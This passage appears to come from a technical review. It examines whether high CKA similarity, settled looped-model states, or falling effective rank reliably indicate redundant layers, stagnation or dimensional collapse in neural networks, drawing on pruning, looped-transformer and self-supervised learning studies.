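This dependence is zero if layer j writes the same update whether or not layer i has acted. In every model, layer pairs with high CKA tended to have less dependence, which gives the redundancy reading some support, but the correlation was only −0.19 in Pythia-6.9B. In Amber, dependence still ranked the damage from removal in the right direction, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.57, but CKA did not.

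Results for Qwen3-8B are less favourable to CKA. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared several ways of choosing layers to remove, including one that exchanges the weights of two layers and measures how much the model's predictions change. The increases in perplexity were:

| Choice of layers | One layer removed | Three layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange test | 2.5% | 10.2% |
| Random control | 6.6% | 17.2% |
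| CKA | 9.6% | 24.3% |

The result shows that much better choices were available, but it does not establish that CKA is worse than chance, because the random control is a single draw for each number of layers.

Garcia ran the same evaluation on Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the best choice of three layers raised perplexity by 28.3%. Usama and Jung counted 81% of distant layer pairs as similar in Llama, against 22% in Qwen3-8B, yet Llama's perplexity rose more when three layers were removed. Two models are too few for a general rule, but they show that the amount of similarity in a heatmap does not directly determine how many layers can be spared.

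One reason is that later layers can amplify a small change. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) study a score based on the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. They prove that, for any dataset with distinct inputs, one can construct a transformer that has perfect accuracy but whose accuracy falls to zero when the layer that changes its input least is removed, however small that change is. In this transformer, later layers magnify that layer's change, while the other layers make large changes in directions that do not affect the answer. The proof is about cosine similarity, but a small enough change to the states also leaves CKA close to 1.

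Similarly, layer 16 of the trained model OLMo barely changes the direction of its input, but removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. The effect of removal also depends on the task. Removing block 23 from Mistral raised its accuracy by about 25% on a set of mathematics problems and lowered it by about 6% on a set of programming problems. Hinostroza and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss of accuracy directly.

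The best evidence that similar layers are redundant comes from vision transformers. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that removing components based on similarity beat random removal in 37 of 46 comparisons, by an average of 5.3 percentage points of accuracy. The advantage was concentrated in ViT and SwinV2, whose similarity varied strongly with depth. In DINOv2, similarity was at least 0.93 at every layer, and almost any moderate selection of components could be removed. High similarity accompanied redundancy in that model, but ranking the layers by similarity was of little use in choosing what to remove.

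Many pruning methods retrain the network after removing layers, which makes the original similarity harder to judge. Usama and Jung halved the depth of 13 models by grouping similar layers, keeping one from each group and briefly fine-tuning the smaller model. They grouped layers by CKA in four models and by cosine similarity in the others, including Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama, perplexity was 35 when they kept the layer in each group that changed its input most, and 450 when they kept the layer most similar to the rest of its group. This choice would hardly matter if the layers within a group were interchangeable. Garcia measured a perplexity of 8.3 for the full model on part of the same test set, so even the better choice raised perplexity substantially.

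A pruned network can also remain similar to the original after it has stopped working. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) removed half the layers from language models. The remaining layers kept a high CKA with the deep layers of the full model, but accuracy on science questions fell to chance. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) found a milder effect when pruning individual weights in image classifiers. At 40% sparsity, CKA with the unpruned model often stayed above 0.8, but accuracy fell much more steeply than CKA, especially in vision transformers.

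A more defensible use of CKA is to pick candidate layers for removal. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) looks for long stretches of similar layers in π₀ and GR00T-N1.5, two models that control robots. It then removes those layers and fine-tunes the smaller model to test whether it still performs the task.

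## Similar iterations in looped models and the inference to stagnation

When successive iterations of a looped model produce nearly identical states, it is tempting to conclude that the later ones are wasted. The argument has two premises:

1. If CKA between iterations is close to 1, the geometry of the hidden states has hardly changed.
2. If the geometry has hardly changed, the iterations have done no useful work.

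To conclude that the loop stagnates, one must also assume that there was useful work left to do. The argument is easier to test in looped models than in stacked ones, because one can often stop the loop after any iteration, pass the state to the output layers and check how good the prediction is.

### LoopFormer and its baselines

Ciccone and colleagues designed LoopFormer, a looped language model, to run at different depths without retraining. The user chooses a number of iterations, up to a maximum L, and divides the time interval from 0 to 1 into that many steps. Each iteration receives its starting time t and step size Δt. These values rescale the inputs to the attention and feedforward layers and control how much of their output is added to the residual stream. Δt is 1/8 with eight equal steps and 1/2 with two, so the looped block can learn to make larger changes when it has fewer iterations.

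Every training batch goes through the model twice, once with all L steps and once with a random shorter schedule. The training loss is

loss = (prediction loss, full run) + 0.1 × (prediction loss, short run) + 0.1 × (consistency loss)

The consistency loss penalises the difference between the end of the short run and the end of the full run. Its gradient affects only the short run, so the full run acts as a fixed target.

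Ciccone and colleagues compare LoopFormer with three other models that can run at several depths. The first is an ordinary looped model with naive early exit, which can stop after any iteration. The second adds the consistency loss to that model. The third, TMLT-EE, applies early exit and the consistency loss to a Time-Modulated Looped Transformer, whose block receives the current iteration number but no step size.

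Ciccone and colleagues then plot CKA between iterations as heatmaps. The baselines have high CKA, which they interpret as stagnation. LoopFormer's states drift, especially in the later iterations, which they take as evidence that its training helps to prevent collapse. They don't say which kernel they used. An RBF kernel with a tiny bandwidth would give high scores regardless of what the loop did, but LoopFormer's lower scores make this explanation unlikely. They list as a limitation that their analysis of hidden states is correlational, not causal.

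Three other measures stay flat across the baselines' iterations: the average cosine between tokens, the curvature of the path from one token's state to the next, and an entropy that describes how widely the tokens spread. This supports the first premise, but less than four independent results would, because all four measures depend only on dot products between states. None of them would detect an iteration that rotated every state in the same way.

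### Perplexity after two, four and eight iterations

The same paper contains a more direct test. Here are the perplexities on The Pile, a large collection of text, for models with a block of three layers:

| Model | 2 iterations | 4 iterations | 8 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive early exit | 12.61 | 11.66 | 11.60 |
| Naive early exit with consistency loss | 15.07 | 12.00 | 11.56 |
| TMLT-EE | 15.79 | 12.18 | 10.70 |
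| LoopFormer | 14.30 | 11.12 | 10.28 |

For the early-exit baselines, a run of four iterations is just the first half of a run of eight, so the last two columns show what iterations five to eight add. (LoopFormer takes larger steps in its shorter runs.)

Stagnation is a fair description of this model, since with naive early exit its last four iterations lower perplexity by only 0.5%. Lower perplexity was possible, because the same architecture reached a perplexity of 10.91 when Ciccone and colleagues trained it only for eight iterations.

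Stagnation is a poor description of TMLT-EE, whose perplexity falls by 12% over the same four iterations, compared with 7.6% for LoopFormer. TMLT-EE's average accuracy on ten language tasks also rises from 41.5% to 44.0%. The heatmap caption attributes high CKA to the "depth-elastic baselines", which Ciccone and colleagues define to include TMLT-EE. If the heatmaps cover TMLT-EE, high CKA accompanied a large improvement. If they show only the naive models, they provide no evidence about TMLT-EE, and the general claim that early-exit baselines stagnate is too broad.

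Naive early exit also has the lowest perplexity of the four after two iterations. Its later iterations may add little because it learned to do most of the computation in the first ones. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (Kolokolov, 2026) reports this effect in small language models with six blocks, each of which runs several times before the next one starts. A learned gate between 0 and 1 scales the updates of every pass after the first. The gates averaged 0.33 when the number of passes during training varied from one to six, and 0.63 when it varied from two to four. Kolokolov's explanation is that a model that must sometimes predict after a single pass has to do most of the computation in that pass. Similar late iterations in such a model result from how it was trained, so they are weak evidence about looping in general.

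One of LoopFormer's results does support using CKA to decide where a model can save computation. States are more similar across its early iterations than across its later ones. Ciccone and colleagues tried every way of dividing the interval into four steps with the step sizes used in training. Perplexity varied by about 1.4 between schedules that used the same amount of compute, and the best schedules took large steps early and small steps late. Merging the iterations with similar states therefore raised perplexity less than merging later ones, at least in a model that had learned to take steps of different sizes.

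### Small changes with large effects

The first premise is unreliable because CKA can stay close to 1 while a low-variance direction changes completely, as the four-example calculation showed. If the output layer reads a yes-or-no answer from that direction, a single iteration can raise accuracy from 50% to 100% while barely lowering the CKA score.

Gated Recurrent Transformers provide similar evidence from a trained language model. In these models a learned gate g, with a value between 0 and 1 for every entry of the state, combines the old state with the block's output o:

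h_new = g ⊙ h_old + (1 − g) ⊙ o

Here ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. Hegazy and colleagues analysed a model with a one-layer prelude, a five-layer block that runs six times, and a five-layer coda. They computed CKA between the state after the prelude and the states after each iteration, and measured the prediction loss at each point. The loss is in nats, so perplexity is e to the power of the loss.

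| Change in state | CKA | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude to iteration 1 | 0.996 | 5.29 | 3.77 |
| Iteration 1 to iteration 2 | about 0.33 to 0.65 | 3.77 | 3.14 |
| Iteration 2 to iteration 6 | at least 0.907 | 3.14 | 2.68 |

The range in the second row covers all comparisons between the first two states and the last five. Hegazy and colleagues describe two phases in the matrix, with a sharp transition between iterations 1 and 2. But the largest fall in loss comes before this transition, where CKA is 0.996. Within the second phase, perplexity falls from about 23 to about 15 even though every pair of states has a CKA above 0.9.

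The first row probably overstates the progress made in iteration 1. Hegazy and colleagues train with a random number of loop iterations, always at least one, so the coda is never trained on the prelude's output. Some of the loss of 5.29 may come from the coda's inability to decode that output. The second phase avoids this problem because the coda is trained on all five states, so it is better evidence against equating similarity with stagnation.

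CKA between the prelude and iteration 1 is high even though the update is about a third as long as the state (relative change 0.324). The update could be a shift shared by all tokens, a rotation, or a change in directions with little variance. Hegazy and colleagues do not distinguish between these possibilities. If the update is mostly a shift or a rotation, the relations between examples are unchanged and the second premise fails, whereas if it lies in low-variance directions, the first premise fails.

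The effective rank of the states levels off at 0.635 after iteration 3, but the later updates have an effective rank of 0.69, so they are not confined to a few directions. This fits the idea that late iterations make many small refinements, though the support is weak without a formula for the effective rank.

Hegazy and colleagues also sorted tokens by their loss after the prelude. Over six iterations, loss fell by 5.02 nats for the hardest tenth and by 0.49 nats for the easiest tenth. CKA could therefore be close to 1 because most tokens are easy and have stopped changing, even while the loop is still updating the hard ones.

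They also compared the loop with GPT-2 Large, an ordinary model with 36 layers. The loop's states from iteration 2 onwards are most similar to those of layer 11, and their CKA with the layers after 20 is below 0.5. Yet the looped model's validation loss is 2.77, close to GPT-2 Large's 2.71, so a loop can nearly match a deep network's loss without reproducing the geometry of its late layers.

### Similarity to the final iteration

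Another approach is to compare each iteration with the final one. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams and Tureci, 2026) uses this comparison to check a new training method for Ouro, a looped language model that runs four iterations per token. Standard reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) rewards only the prediction after the final iteration. The new method, Reward Latent Thought Trajectories (RLTT), distributes the reward over the predictions after all four. Williams and Tureci worried that this might force the early states to match the final one too soon, leaving nothing for later iterations to refine.

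They computed linear CKA between each iteration and the fourth, using the last prompt token of 30 competition mathematics problems. They also tested the model with the number of iterations capped at one to four, including on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Training | Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLTT | CKA with iteration 4 | 0.849 | 0.869 | 0.978 | 1 |
| RLTT | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | 37.4 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 86.0 |
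| GRPO | CKA with iteration 4 | 0.836 | 0.788 | 0.974 | 1 |
| GRPO | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | 32.4 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 71.6 |

Williams and Tureci conclude that RLTT does not cause premature convergence, because its states approach the final one gradually. They interpret the dip under GRPO as a drift away from the final representation, followed by a late correction.

The accuracies do not fit this interpretation well. The second iteration more than doubles accuracy under both methods, although similarity to the final state hardly rises under one and falls under the other. Most of the rise in similarity comes later, when accuracy improves by only about five points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the fourth iteration raised accuracy from 93.1% to 94.0% under RLTT but lowered it from 62.4% to 59.7% under GRPO. The third iteration's CKA with the fourth was nevertheless almost the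 same for both methods (0.978 and 0.974).

The comparison is rough because the CKA scores describe one token per prompt, whereas capping the iterations affects every token of a long answer, and the two tests use different problems. With 30 prompts, CKA can also be substantial by chance. The accuracies are better evidence that later iterations remain useful under RLTT, since accuracy improves with each iteration on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

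### Settling on right and wrong answers

The second premise fails most clearly when a loop has finished. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied Tiny Recursive Models, small networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly updating a hidden state. They gave two of these models 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles and extended the usual 16 steps to 512. The share of puzzles solved at least once rose from 59.2% to 87.5% in the model with attention, and from 74.4% to 91.9% in the one without.

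The attention model solved 592 puzzles by step 16 and 283 later, and never solved the other 125. Krishna and colleagues measured the relative change in the state from one step to the next. At step 16, the median change in one of the state's two parts was 0.025 for puzzles already solved and 0.763 for those the model would solve later. The pattern was clearer when they aligned each run to the step at which it first reached the solution. At that step, the other part of the state changed by an unusually large amount, with the median change rising from 0.238 to 0.878 among the late solvers, and then it almost stopped changing. Of the 875 solved puzzles, 859 remained solved at every later step.

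Krishna and colleagues did not compute CKA, but for the solved puzzles it would be close to 1 between steps if the remaining changes in state are small compared with the differences between puzzles. Inferring stagnation from that similarity would mistake a finished computation for a stalled one. On the puzzles that the model never solved, the states kept changing a great deal through all 512 steps, so low similarity is not evidence of progress either.

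The settled states are also less stable than their similarity suggests. Krishna and colleagues calculated how much a single step changes the size of a small disturbance. At step 512, a disturbance along the direction in which the state was already moving shrank to about 0.3 of its size in solved puzzles and doubled in unsolved ones. But even in solved puzzles, a disturbance in another direction grew by a factor of about 27. A loop can therefore return nearly the same state at every step and still be sensitive to a change that its own updates never produce.

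Other looped models settle on wrong answers. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined a Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a related network that solved 55.0% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. Its loss fell smoothly with each step when averaged over puzzles, but on individual puzzles it usually stayed flat for many steps before dropping suddenly to zero, or never dropped.

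Some of the plateaus came from false fixed points, which correspond to wrong solutions. Ren and Liu mapped one case in which a correct and a false fixed point competed. The model solved the puzzle in one or two steps if its state started nearer the correct point, but if the state started nearer the false one, it stayed there for many steps or for good. The false fixed point was a shallow minimum in the number of Sudoku rule violations in the corresponding grids, so that number had to rise slightly before the state could reach the correct solution.

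The model could often solve these puzzles in another form. Swapping two digits throughout a Sudoku, such as 3 and 7, gives an equivalent puzzle that the model processes differently. Ren and Liu ran the same model on nine relabelled versions of each puzzle and took a majority vote among the runs that halted, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Using several training checkpoints and adding easier puzzles to the training data raised it to 96.9%. A state stuck at a false fixed point is fully stagnant, but the evidence for this is the wrong answer and the success of other attempts.

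Ren and Liu also found the opposite problem on very easy puzzles. When only one row or one cell was missing, the model often reached the right answer within a few steps and then changed it to a wrong one. It remained stable on only about 75% of such puzzles. Lower similarity between late iterations would have been a sign that the model was losing a correct answer. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed the problem.

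In Krishna and colleagues' models, the internal state kept changing on most of the unsolved puzzles, whereas in Ren and Liu's model it settled on some of the puzzles the model failed to solve. A similarity threshold that separates success from failure in one kind of model may therefore be useless in another.

### A direction that settles while the loss rises

In one of Kolokolov's models, the state settles while the predictions get worse. This model ran each block exactly twice throughout training. Kolokolov then ran each block up to six times and tracked the direction and length of the states separately.

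The direction settled. The cosine distance between successive states, which is one minus their cosine, fell from 0.020 at the second pass to 0.003 at the sixth. The length kept growing by about 9% per pass. If the length grows by a factor r and the cosine distance is δ, the relative change follows from the law of cosines:

relative change = √((r − 1)² + 2rδ)

With r = 1.089 and δ = 0.0031, this gives 0.121, close to the 0.124 that Kolokolov measured at the sixth pass. Even if the direction stopped changing, the relative change would stay at about 0.09. Someone using only this measure would conclude that the loop had not converged.

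But the blocks and the output layer in this model normalise the length of a state before processing it, so they use only its direction. Judged by direction, the loop was converging. Its validation loss still rose from 2.92 after two passes to 4.06 after six. The loss also rose in a second training run with a different random seed, but only to 3.43, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Kolokolov attributes the increase to the direction settling towards a state that the output layer never received in training.

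Linear CKA ignores a uniform increase in vector length, so it would probably be high between these late passes. But the passes are worse than stagnant, because the loss is higher than it was earlier in the loop.

Kolokolov argues that a rule for stopping a loop should be based on its outputs, such as how much the predicted next-token distribution changes from pass to pass. This is safer than using only hidden states but can still mislead. At the third pass, the distribution changed by 0.038 nats (Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over predictions from all six blocks) in the model trained with two passes and by 0.045 nats in one trained with two to four. Although these changes were similar in size, the loss rose by 0.09 in the first model and fell by 0.02 in the second. Only a comparison with the correct tokens could show whether the change helped.

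Training at several depths brings the stability of the state and the stability of the prediction closer together. In the model trained with two to four passes, the state's direction settled while the loss stayed between 2.91 and 2.95 from two passes to eight. For such a model, a settled state is reasonable evidence of a stable prediction, though that prediction may still be poor.

### Evidence that would establish stagnation

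Testing for stagnation mainly requires measuring performance after every iteration, on the same inputs. The output layers must have learned to read the intermediate states, because otherwise they may be the cause of a poor score. If they have learned to read only the last state, one can train a separate classifier for each iteration, as Kornblith and colleagues did for each layer of their overly deep convolutional network. If performance stops improving from one iteration to the next, that is much stronger evidence of stagnation than a high CKA.

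One must then show that the model could still have improved. This is easiest for tasks with checkable answers, where one can discard the inputs that the model has already solved. For the remaining inputs, a correct answer from an equivalent input or a different starting state shows that the model could have done better. Language modelling has no point at which the task is fully solved, because even a perfect model could not predict every token. One must instead compare the model with a similar one that reaches a lower loss, such as the looped model that Ciccone and colleagues trained only for eight iterations.

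The test also has to run long enough. Among the Sudoku puzzles that Krishna and colleagues' attention model solved after step 16, the median solution came at step 62, and a quarter took more than 130 steps. A plateau of 20 or 30 iterations would therefore have been weak evidence that the model was stuck. Long runs of language models should be interpreted more cautiously, since the loss may rise only because the loop is running for more iterations than it did in training.

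Once these tests have established stagnation, measures of the hidden state can help identify its cause. A state that has settled on a wrong answer may need a different starting point, as with Ren and Liu's relabelled puzzles. A state that is still moving may only need more time, and the attention model's state was still moving on 283 of the 408 puzzles it had not solved by step 16. The relative change of each state is better than CKA for distinguishing these cases, because it is measured separately for each example and detects rotations, but it should be reported along with the changes in direction and length.

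## Falling effective rank and the inference to dimensional collapse

The inference from a falling effective rank to dimensional collapse rests on two assumptions, either of which can fail. The first is that a steeper spectrum means the hidden states use fewer directions. The second is that using fewer directions means the network has lost information the task needs.

Suppose a layer multiplies one of four equal directions by ten. The singular values change from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (10, 1, 1, 1), and the participation ratio falls from 4 to 1.06. The other three directions are unchanged, and the next layer could restore the balance by dividing the first direction by ten. More generally, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *LiDAR* that a simple linear map can change the spectrum arbitrarily. Information is permanently lost only if a singular value falls to zero or becomes so small that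 noise or rounding error swamps it.

Small directions can still be harder to use. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) examines this with a linear readout that has a fixed ridge penalty on the size of its weights. With a penalty of 1, the readout of a direction with variance λ misses a share 1/(1 + λ)² of the target's variance. This gives the following errors for two independent directions:

| Variances | Effective rank (entropy, squared) | Error if the target is the larger direction | Error if the target is the smaller direction |
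|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.38 | 13% | 69% |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.96 | 21% | 31% |

Both sets of states contain the same information, but the set with lower effective rank is better when the larger direction accounts for more than about 83% of the target's variance. Below that share, the target depends enough on the smaller direction that the set with higher effective rank is better.

### Attention and the loss of differences between tokens

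The best-known theoretical result on rank collapse concerns attention. An attention layer replaces each token's state with a weighted average of the tokens' states and then applies a linear map. Averaging makes the states more similar, so repeated attention can make them all alike.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, measure the remaining differences by the residual res(X) = X − 1xᵀ, where x is the single vector that best approximates all the token states. They consider a network of L attention layers with H heads each, without skip connections or feedforward networks, and prove that

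‖res(output)‖ ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖^(3^L), where c = 4βH/√d_qk

Here d_qk is the width of the queries and keys, and β bounds the size of the weight matrices. The size ‖·‖ of a matrix is the geometric mean of its largest row sum and largest column sum of absolute values.

Under the bound, a layer turns a residual of size r into one of at most cr³. With c = 1 and r = 0.5, the residual is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Dong and colleagues call this doubly exponential convergence because the exponent of r grows exponentially with the depth L.

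The cube arises because the attention weights depend on the tokens. Fixed averaging weights would typically shrink the residual by a constant factor per layer. In attention, the part of the scores that distinguishes one token's weights from another's is a product of two residuals, so it has size r². When the tokens are already similar, they all receive almost the same weighted average. The small differences in weights multiply differences of size r between tokens, which gives r³.

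The bound shrinks to zero only if r√c < 1, so it does not guarantee collapse for every input. Dong and colleagues found in their experiments that collapse was much more widespread than the bound implies.

Skip connections change the result because they add each layer's input to its output. Multiplying out such a network gives a sum over paths that each pass through some layers and skip the rest. One path skips every layer and carries the input through unchanged. Dong and colleagues use this path to prove that infinitely many choices of weights keep the residual from shrinking, however deep the network is. This shows that a network with skip connections can avoid collapse, but not that a trained one will. Feedforward networks can also slow the convergence, because they multiply c in the bound by the largest factor by which they can stretch the difference between two inputs.

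When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from the trained language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the residual fell rapidly towards zero relative to the size of the states. They did not retrain the models, so the feedforward networks received unfamiliar inputs and may have counteracted the collapse less than they would have after retraining.

Another experiment connects this collapse to a loss of useful information. Dong and colleagues trained small transformers to memorise labels, sort letters and find the convex hull of a set of points. They then computed predictions from paths of a single length. Paths through one layer reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing.

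They also tested a looped model, a single transformer layer that they trained to move two points around a circle and then applied repeatedly to its own output. Without skip connections or a feedforward network, the two points converged, though this was hardly visible at a hidden width of 128. Adding either component stopped or greatly slowed the convergence. Skip connections also tended to keep the points from moving at all, so they can slow the model's progress while protecting against collapse.

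Changing the attention weights might also help. Ordinary attention makes the weights each token assigns sum to one. Doubly stochastic attention also makes the weights each token receives sum to one, so no token can dominate the averages. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, prove that pure doubly stochastic attention still collapses doubly exponentially, using an approximation that holds when the attention scores are small.

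Trained models with skip connections gave a more favourable result. Lapenna and colleagues multiplied attention matrices along paths through randomly chosen layers and heads, and compared how close the products were to rank one. Doubly stochastic attention preserved rank better on 98.6% of paths in a news classifier, 78.8% in a classifier of cats and dogs, and 65.5% in a classifier of handwritten digits. But in the hidden states, it had a clear advantage only in the news classifier. The rank of the attention matrices is therefore an unreliable substitute for the rank of the hidden states, which also depend on the input and the other weights.

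Token vectors in a trained model can point in nearly the same direction despite skip connections. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained GPT-2 Medium and found that the cosine similarity between tokens peaked near 1 in layers 12 and 24. Carrying a running average of the attention scores from layer to layer lowered the similarity and improved perplexity from 20.85 to 19.61. However, this design also changed the weight of the skip connections, so greater token diversity may not explain the improvement. The cosines could also be high because all tokens share a component, which need not prevent the model from distinguishing them.

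### Why centring can hide this collapse

Centring removes exactly the vector that pure attention drives all tokens towards. If size is measured by the sum of squared entries, the residual is the centred activation matrix HX. This residual can shrink without any change in its normalised spectrum while the uncentred matrix approaches rank one, as in the earlier toy example of tokens crowding around one point.

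For example, suppose that the tokens vary equally along ten directions, all perpendicular to their mean. The table compares participation ratios as the variation shrinks relative to the shared vector:

| Squared size of variation ÷ squared size of shared part | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 10 |

The shared vector can also raise the uncentred participation ratio. If the tokens vary along only one direction, the centred ratio is 1, but the uncentred ratio is 2 when the variation and the shared vector are equally large.

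Centring is appropriate for counting the directions in which tokens differ, but the centred effective rank does not show how small those differences have become. The relative residual, ‖HX‖/‖X‖, measures this. If it is tiny while the centred effective rank is high, the tokens are close together but still differ in many directions, and a later layer might be able to amplify those differences. The theorem of Dong and colleagues bounds only the size of the residual, so it does not predict how the centred effective rank changes.

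### Collapse in contrastive learning

Research on dimensional collapse in self-supervised learning usually concerns variation between images rather than between tokens. Contrastive methods make two distorted copies of each image, for example by cropping or colouring them differently, and train the network to give the two copies similar states and different images dissimilar ones. Pushing the states of different images apart prevents them from all shrinking to a single point, but it does not guarantee that they vary along every available direction.

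In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained a model on ImageNet with the contrastive method SimCLR and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional outputs. They found that several of the matrix's singular values were nearly zero, and identified two possible causes by analyzing linear networks.

The first cause is strong distortion. In a network with one weight matrix W, training follows dW/dt = WM, where M is the weighted covariance of the differences between images minus the weighted covariance of the differences between distorted copies. If M is fixed, W(t) = W(0)e^(Mt). By time 3, a direction with eigenvalue 1 grows twentyfold, while one with eigenvalue −1 shrinks to 5% of its original size. The network therefore loses directions in which distortion changes an image more than images differ from each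 other. If the distortions mostly change colour, losing those directions may help the network recognise shapes but would harm its performance on a task that depends on colour.

The second cause occurs even with weak distortion, in networks with at least two layers. Once the weight matrices have aligned, their singular values σ₁ and σ₂ for a given direction follow

dσ₁/dt = mσ₁σ₂² and dσ₂/dt = mσ₂σ₁²

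where m is the strength of M along that direction. If both start at the same value s, each grows at a rate of ms³. A direction that starts twice as large therefore initially grows eight times as fast. The slow directions fall behind without shrinking, so the effective rank can decrease even though no direction has disappeared.

Most contrastive methods add a small network, called a projector, between the encoder and the loss and discard it after training. Without a projector, Jing and colleagues found dimensional collapse in the encoder's own output. They tested the quality of that output with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels:

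| Projector during training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Two-layer nonlinear | 66.5 |
| Fixed, low-rank and diagonal | 62.7 |
| Fixed, low-rank | 62.3 |
| Trainable, linear | 61.1 |
| None | 51.5 |

The collapsed encoder was the least accurate, which supports the link between low rank and lost information. But the fixed low-rank projectors gave slightly higher accuracy than the trainable linear one, even though they confined the states used in the loss to fewer directions. Low rank at the projector's output seems to have protected the encoder. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* describes the same contrast across methods, which collapse to different degrees after the projector but not before it. So a low effective rank at the projector's output is poor evidence of collapse in the encoder's states, which are the ones people go on to use.

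### Predicting performance from rank

In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found that effective rank measured after the projector helps predict the encoder's quality. RankMe is the version of effective rank that uses the entropy of the singular values without squaring them, usually computed from 25,600 images. It requires no labels, so it can help researchers choose between training settings when they can't measure accuracy.

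The RankMe paper compared 110 models trained with five methods and tested them on 11 datasets. Within a method, models with higher RankMe usually had higher accuracy. Choosing settings by RankMe instead of labelled validation data lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average.

The theoretical argument for RankMe starts from the rule that a linear map cannot increase rank. If Z has rank R, the predictions ZW + 1bᵀ have rank at most R + 1, which limits how closely they can match a label matrix of higher rank. This restricts how low the squared error can go, but accuracy can be perfect at a much lower rank, since a linear classifier that picks the highest of ten scores can separate ten classes placed around a circle in two dimensions. The argument also concerns exact rank, which stays the same however small a non-zero singular value becomes. The support for RankMe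 therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advise comparing ranks only between models trained with the same method. Even within a method there were exceptions, such as a dataset of car models on which the most accurate VICReg encoder did not have the highest rank.

Thilak and colleagues found a larger exception in I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the hidden states of missing image regions. During training, its effective rank rose early and then fell rapidly, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank. Stopping training when the rank began to fall would have produced a worse model.

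Their alternative, LiDAR, counts only directions that distinguish images from one another better than they distinguish altered copies of the same image. It divides the covariance between images by the covariance within them and takes the effective rank of the result:

Σ_LiDAR = Σ_within^(−1/2) Σ_between Σ_within^(−1/2)

The next table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and the accuracy of a linear classifier. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. The LiDAR scores come from I-JEPA's student encoder, which training updates directly.

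| Settings varied in I-JEPA | RankMe | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Weight decay | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Size of regions to predict | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Size of visible context | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| All of the above | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Random combinations | 0.83 | 0.84 |

In the first comparison covering all settings, the model with the highest RankMe had an accuracy of 56.8%, compared with 67.9% for the model selected using LiDAR and 70.6% for the best model. RankMe did almost as well as LiDAR when Thilak and colleagues sampled settings at random, perhaps because a random search includes more settings that clearly fail.

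Part of LiDAR's advantage comes from the choice of encoder. I-JEPA has a student encoder and a teacher encoder, which is a slowly updated copy of the student. On altered images, RankMe's τ was 0.75 with the student and 0.57 with the teacher. RankMe also selected the same model as LiDAR when computed from the student.

Later results are mixed. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) examines 30 combinations of image and text encoders. Enlarging the text encoder raised RankMe substantially, while enlarging the image encoder had little effect, and the accuracy of linear classifiers followed a similar pattern. However, a larger text encoder can reduce accuracy when the model classifies images by matching them to text descriptions without further training. A higher rank may therefore accompany better performance in one use of a model and worse performance in another.

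*Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) compares four encoders for detecting disease. Their order by effective rank differs from their order by diagnostic performance. The encoders had different training objectives, so the comparison does not meet the conditions that Garrido and colleagues set for RankMe. Fine-tuning the encoders to detect Alzheimer's disease concentrated the variance of three of them in fewer directions at intermediate or later depths.

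*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) relates the performance of 108 small language models to the effective rank of the matrix that turns their last hidden state into token scores. The rank predicts performance but does not determine it. Because this rank is a property of the weights, it is only indirect evidence about hidden states.

### When a good classifier has a low rank

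A supervised classifier's hidden states can lose most of their directions of variation because the classifier has learned the task well. In neural collapse, the hidden states of all examples in a class converge to that class's mean. With C classes, the activation matrix then has only C distinct rows, so its rank is at most C. Centring reduces the maximum to C − 1. A ten-class classifier with 512 neurons in its last hidden layer could therefore have a centred effective rank of 9 and still separate every class perfectly.

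*Deep Tabular Representation Corrector* (2026) applies this reasoning to networks for tabular data. It reports that higher singular-value entropy often accompanies worse performance. Its correction method lowers this entropy while continuing to train on the labels, so that examples of the same class move closer together.

This is consistent with RankMe. A classifier trained for one task can discard differences within a class without doing worse at that task, but a self-supervised encoder has to serve tasks that nobody has specified yet, so the directions it discards may turn out to matter.

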